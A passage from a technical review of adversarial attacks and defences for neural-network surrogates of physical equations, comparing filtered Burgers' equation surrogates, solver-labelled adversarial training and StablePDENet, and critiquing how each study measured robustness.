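| 40% smooth, 60% randomly perturbed | No | 3.97% | 4.53% | 8.49% |
| Smooth inputs | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% | 5.22% |
| Active learning | No | 1.69% | 1.74% | 3.42% |
| Active learning | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% | 2.04% |

The 87% reduction in the abstract of *Beyond Uniform Sampling* is for the sum of clean error and error under attack. Error under attack fell by 93%, and clean error by 63%.

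The filter alone reduced error under attack by 78%, and active learning alone reduced it by 86%. Together they brought the error to 0.83%. If each had cut the error by the same proportion with the other present, the result would have been 0.38%. The two parts therefore overlap, although the team calls the combination synergistic.

Random perturbations, with no search for weak points, achieved nearly three quarters of active learning's improvement under attack. Some of the remaining improvement may come from longer training. The other surrogates trained for 200 passes through their data, while active learning added 100 passes after each of about 28 rounds. If each round continued from the previous weights, the actively trained surrogates processed about eight times as many examples. The extra training could also help explain their much lower clean error.

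Each score comes from a single training run, and the paper doesn't give the number of test inputs. The drop from 12.15% is probably too large to be chance, but the drop from 1.74% to 0.83% when the filter is added to active learning would need repeated runs to confirm.

### An attack with two settings

The team appears to have run new attacks on each trained surrogate with the filter in place. They used differential evolution, the same kind of search as in the reactor study, and ran it for 40 iterations instead of the 30 used during training.

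The perturbation was a smooth bump of fixed width, covering about 20 of the 64 points. Its height was at most 0.3, or roughly 30% to 60% of an ordinary input's peak. The attacker could choose only the bump's centre and height. Trying all 64 centres with 61 heights would take fewer than 4,000 runs of the surrogate per input, so the team could have checked nearly every possible attack. The training data also contained bumps, so the test provides little evidence about other perturbations.

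The search seems to have missed the worst cases, because the best surrogate had a lower error under attack (0.83%) than on clean inputs (1.21%). The attacker could always choose a bump of height zero, so the worst error on a set of inputs can't be lower than the clean error on the same set. Either the search failed to find the worst bumps, or it maximised something other than the reported error, or the two scores come from different inputs.

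The team lists PGD as a test for future work. PGD could change all 64 values independently, and the largest bump's L2 length, about 0.89, would be a natural limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack's objective would also matter. When Sun attacked surrogates of Burgers' equation by maximising the change in the model's own output, the average gap between model and solver was 0.10 at the largest perturbation limit. Attacks that maximised this gap directly, using the solver's gradient as well as the model's, reached 0.73.

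### Does the filter remove the perturbation?

The bumps in this test have almost no high-frequency content, which counts against the team's explanation that the bottleneck weakens high-frequency perturbations. About 99.9% of a bump's energy lies in its average value and its four lowest frequencies. Ordinary inputs consist of the same four frequencies, so thirty-two numbers are more than enough to describe both.

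Erasing the bump would also make the measured error worse. A rough calculation that ignores the equation's nonlinear term suggests that the largest bump changes the true solution by between a third and a half, so a surrogate that ignored such a bump would have an error of about that size. The team argues that a small input change barely alters the true solution, but these changes aren't small. If the attacks used bumps near the limit, even the undefended surrogate, with an error of 12.15%, reproduced most of the change, and the best surrogate reproduced nearly all of it.

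The filter probably helps the surrogate respond to the bump more accurately, but the bottleneck may not be the reason, because any extra layer might have helped. Testing a layer of similar size that doesn't narrow to 32 numbers would show whether the bottleneck matters, and so would reporting the learned value of w, which the paper omits.

The right response to a bump depends on its cause. If the velocity really changed, the surrogate should follow the change. If a faulty sensor produced a false reading, a laboratory wants the solution for the unaltered input, and the best surrogate could be wrong by a third or more. The team gives sensor noise and calibration drift as realistic causes of the bumps, but its error measure rewards surrogates for following the bump, which is the wrong behaviour in those cases.

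### What physics offers a defender

Physical equations can show which input changes shouldn't matter. In this version of Burgers' equation, viscosity shrinks a ripple with ten waves around the loop to about 0.005% of its original size by time 1. A surrogate that responds strongly to such a ripple is wrong, and a filter can remove the ripple with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in three-dimensional turbulence. One step of the solver shrank a random small-scale perturbation to 42% of its size, while an ordinary surrogate enlarged it slightly, to 104%. In the surrogate's most sensitive direction, a perturbation grew 2.86-fold in one step, compared with 1.04-fold for the fastest growth they found in the solver. But the solver left large-scale perturbations nearly unchanged, so this kind of filtering can't remove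 them.

A defender can also put a prediction into the governing equation and measure the residual, the difference between the equation's two sides. For some steady problems, such as the Poisson equation with fixed boundary values, a small residual everywhere guarantees a small error. Sun warns that a small residual is weaker evidence for problems that change over time. Many surrogates also predict only the final state, which isn't enough to calculate the rate of change in the equation.

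The equation must also contain the right parameters. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained with a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a flow) falsified from 100 to 40. The network's training loss was 0.004, well below the study's alarm level of 0.01, but its prediction was wrong by 128%.

A solver gives the most direct check because it can compute the right answer for the input the surrogate received. But reactor simulations are too slow for more than occasional checks, and a false sensor reading would make the solver's answer wrong too.

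Solvers are easier to use before deployment, to label perturbed training inputs. On Burgers' equation, Sun measured how much an attack increased each surrogate's squared error:

| Training | Increase in error under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0092 |
| Random perturbations, original solutions | 0.0428 |
| Random perturbations, recomputed solutions | 0.0080 |
| Attacks using the solver's gradient, recomputed solutions | 0.0031 |

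Keeping the original solutions made the surrogate far more vulnerable. On flow through porous material, however, random perturbations worked slightly better with the original solutions than with recomputed ones. Training on attacks that use the solver's gradient gave the best result there too, but it needs a lot of memory and time, and Sun could complete only six rounds of it on the Navier–Stokes equations.

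Dai and colleagues reduced the computation needed by attacking the surrogate alone and running the solver once for each state they selected. Training on these states, along with states from the surrogate's own runs and from probes of the solver, raised the median time before a simulation failed from 21 steps to 721. The same amount of new ordinary data raised it only to 47. These figures don't measure resistance to an attacker, but they show that well-chosen states can improve stability over long runs much more than extra ordinary data.

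### StablePDENet

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, applied adversarial training to a DeepONet without a filter or solver-generated training data. Their network learns by reducing the residual of the governing equation. During training, PGD alters the input to increase the residual, and the network then trains on the altered input. Because the input is part of the equation, altering it also changes the correct answer.

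For each equation, the team attacked 2,000 inputs and recomputed the true solutions with a conventional solver. These are relative L2 errors from the January 2026 version:

| Equation and altered input | Ordinary training, clean | StablePDENet, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | StablePDENet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson, 1D, source | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1,054% | 1.2% |
| Poisson, 2D, source | 11.3% | 10.5% | 53.2% | 9.7% |
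| Heat, initial temperature | 1.9% | 3.4% | 59.1% | 3.6% |
| Heat, source | 2.4% | 4.2% | 72.8% | 4.7% |
| Diffusion–reaction, source | 2.9% | 3.1% | 75.2% | 3.6% |

The 1,054% error probably occurred because ordinary training did not prepare the network for jagged changes to its inputs. The training inputs for that problem were all cubic curves, which four numbers can describe, but the network read each curve at 100 points.

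Huang and colleagues also measured the largest factor by which each network could amplify a small input change. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation, this factor is 1/π², or about 0.10, for the exact solution. It was 27.7 for the ordinary network and 0.29 for StablePDENet. Adversarial training therefore removed most of the excess sensitivity, and the network still responded to its input.

Greater robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs for the heat equation, where error on those inputs rose by more than 70% in both tests. The paper's text describes StablePDENet as more accurate on them in the first test, but its table shows the opposite.

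The scores under attack are also weaker evidence than they look, because both networks faced the same altered inputs, so at most one of them faced an attack designed against it. The ordinary network's huge errors suggest that it was the target. If so, StablePDENet's scores show that it resists perturbations built for another network, which is much easier than resisting perturbations built for it. A new PGD attack on StablePDENet itself would settle this. The January version also gives the perturbation budget only for a slow-flow problem. At a budget of 0.5, the error in horizontal velocity for that problem reached 126% for the ordinary network and 11% for StablePDENet.

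### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* are between surrogates with and without the filter, both trained on smooth inputs, because they had the same data, number of passes and type of attack. Comparisons with active learning are less fair because of the extra training. The 600-simulation limit also counts only training examples, so it excludes any simulations used to score attacks during training.

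The 0.83% can't be ranked against StablePDENet's scores because the two studies used different equations, training data and attacks. The filtered surrogate was trained on 600 simulations and tested against bumps with two adjustable settings. StablePDENet was trained on new input functions at each of about 50,000 steps and tested against changes to every input value. Neither team tested the other's method, and the Burgers study has no comparison with standard adversarial training.

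The reactor results of Roy and colleagues aren't a suitable baseline either, because that study didn't rerun the simulation on the altered inputs. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* also misstates those results at one point. It describes clean errors below 10⁻⁵ that grew by five orders of magnitude, but the reactor models' clean errors were above 1%.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a diffusion purifier on a neural operator. The closest methods denoise the surrogate's own predictions, not attacked inputs, and Dai and colleagues list them among ways to stabilise long simulations. A first test could put a diffusion purifier in front of the Burgers surrogate and attack the two together with PGD. It should report the error against both the solution for the original input and the solution for the altered input. When the alteration substantially changes the correct solution, a purifier that recovers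 the original solution will have a large error against the new one.
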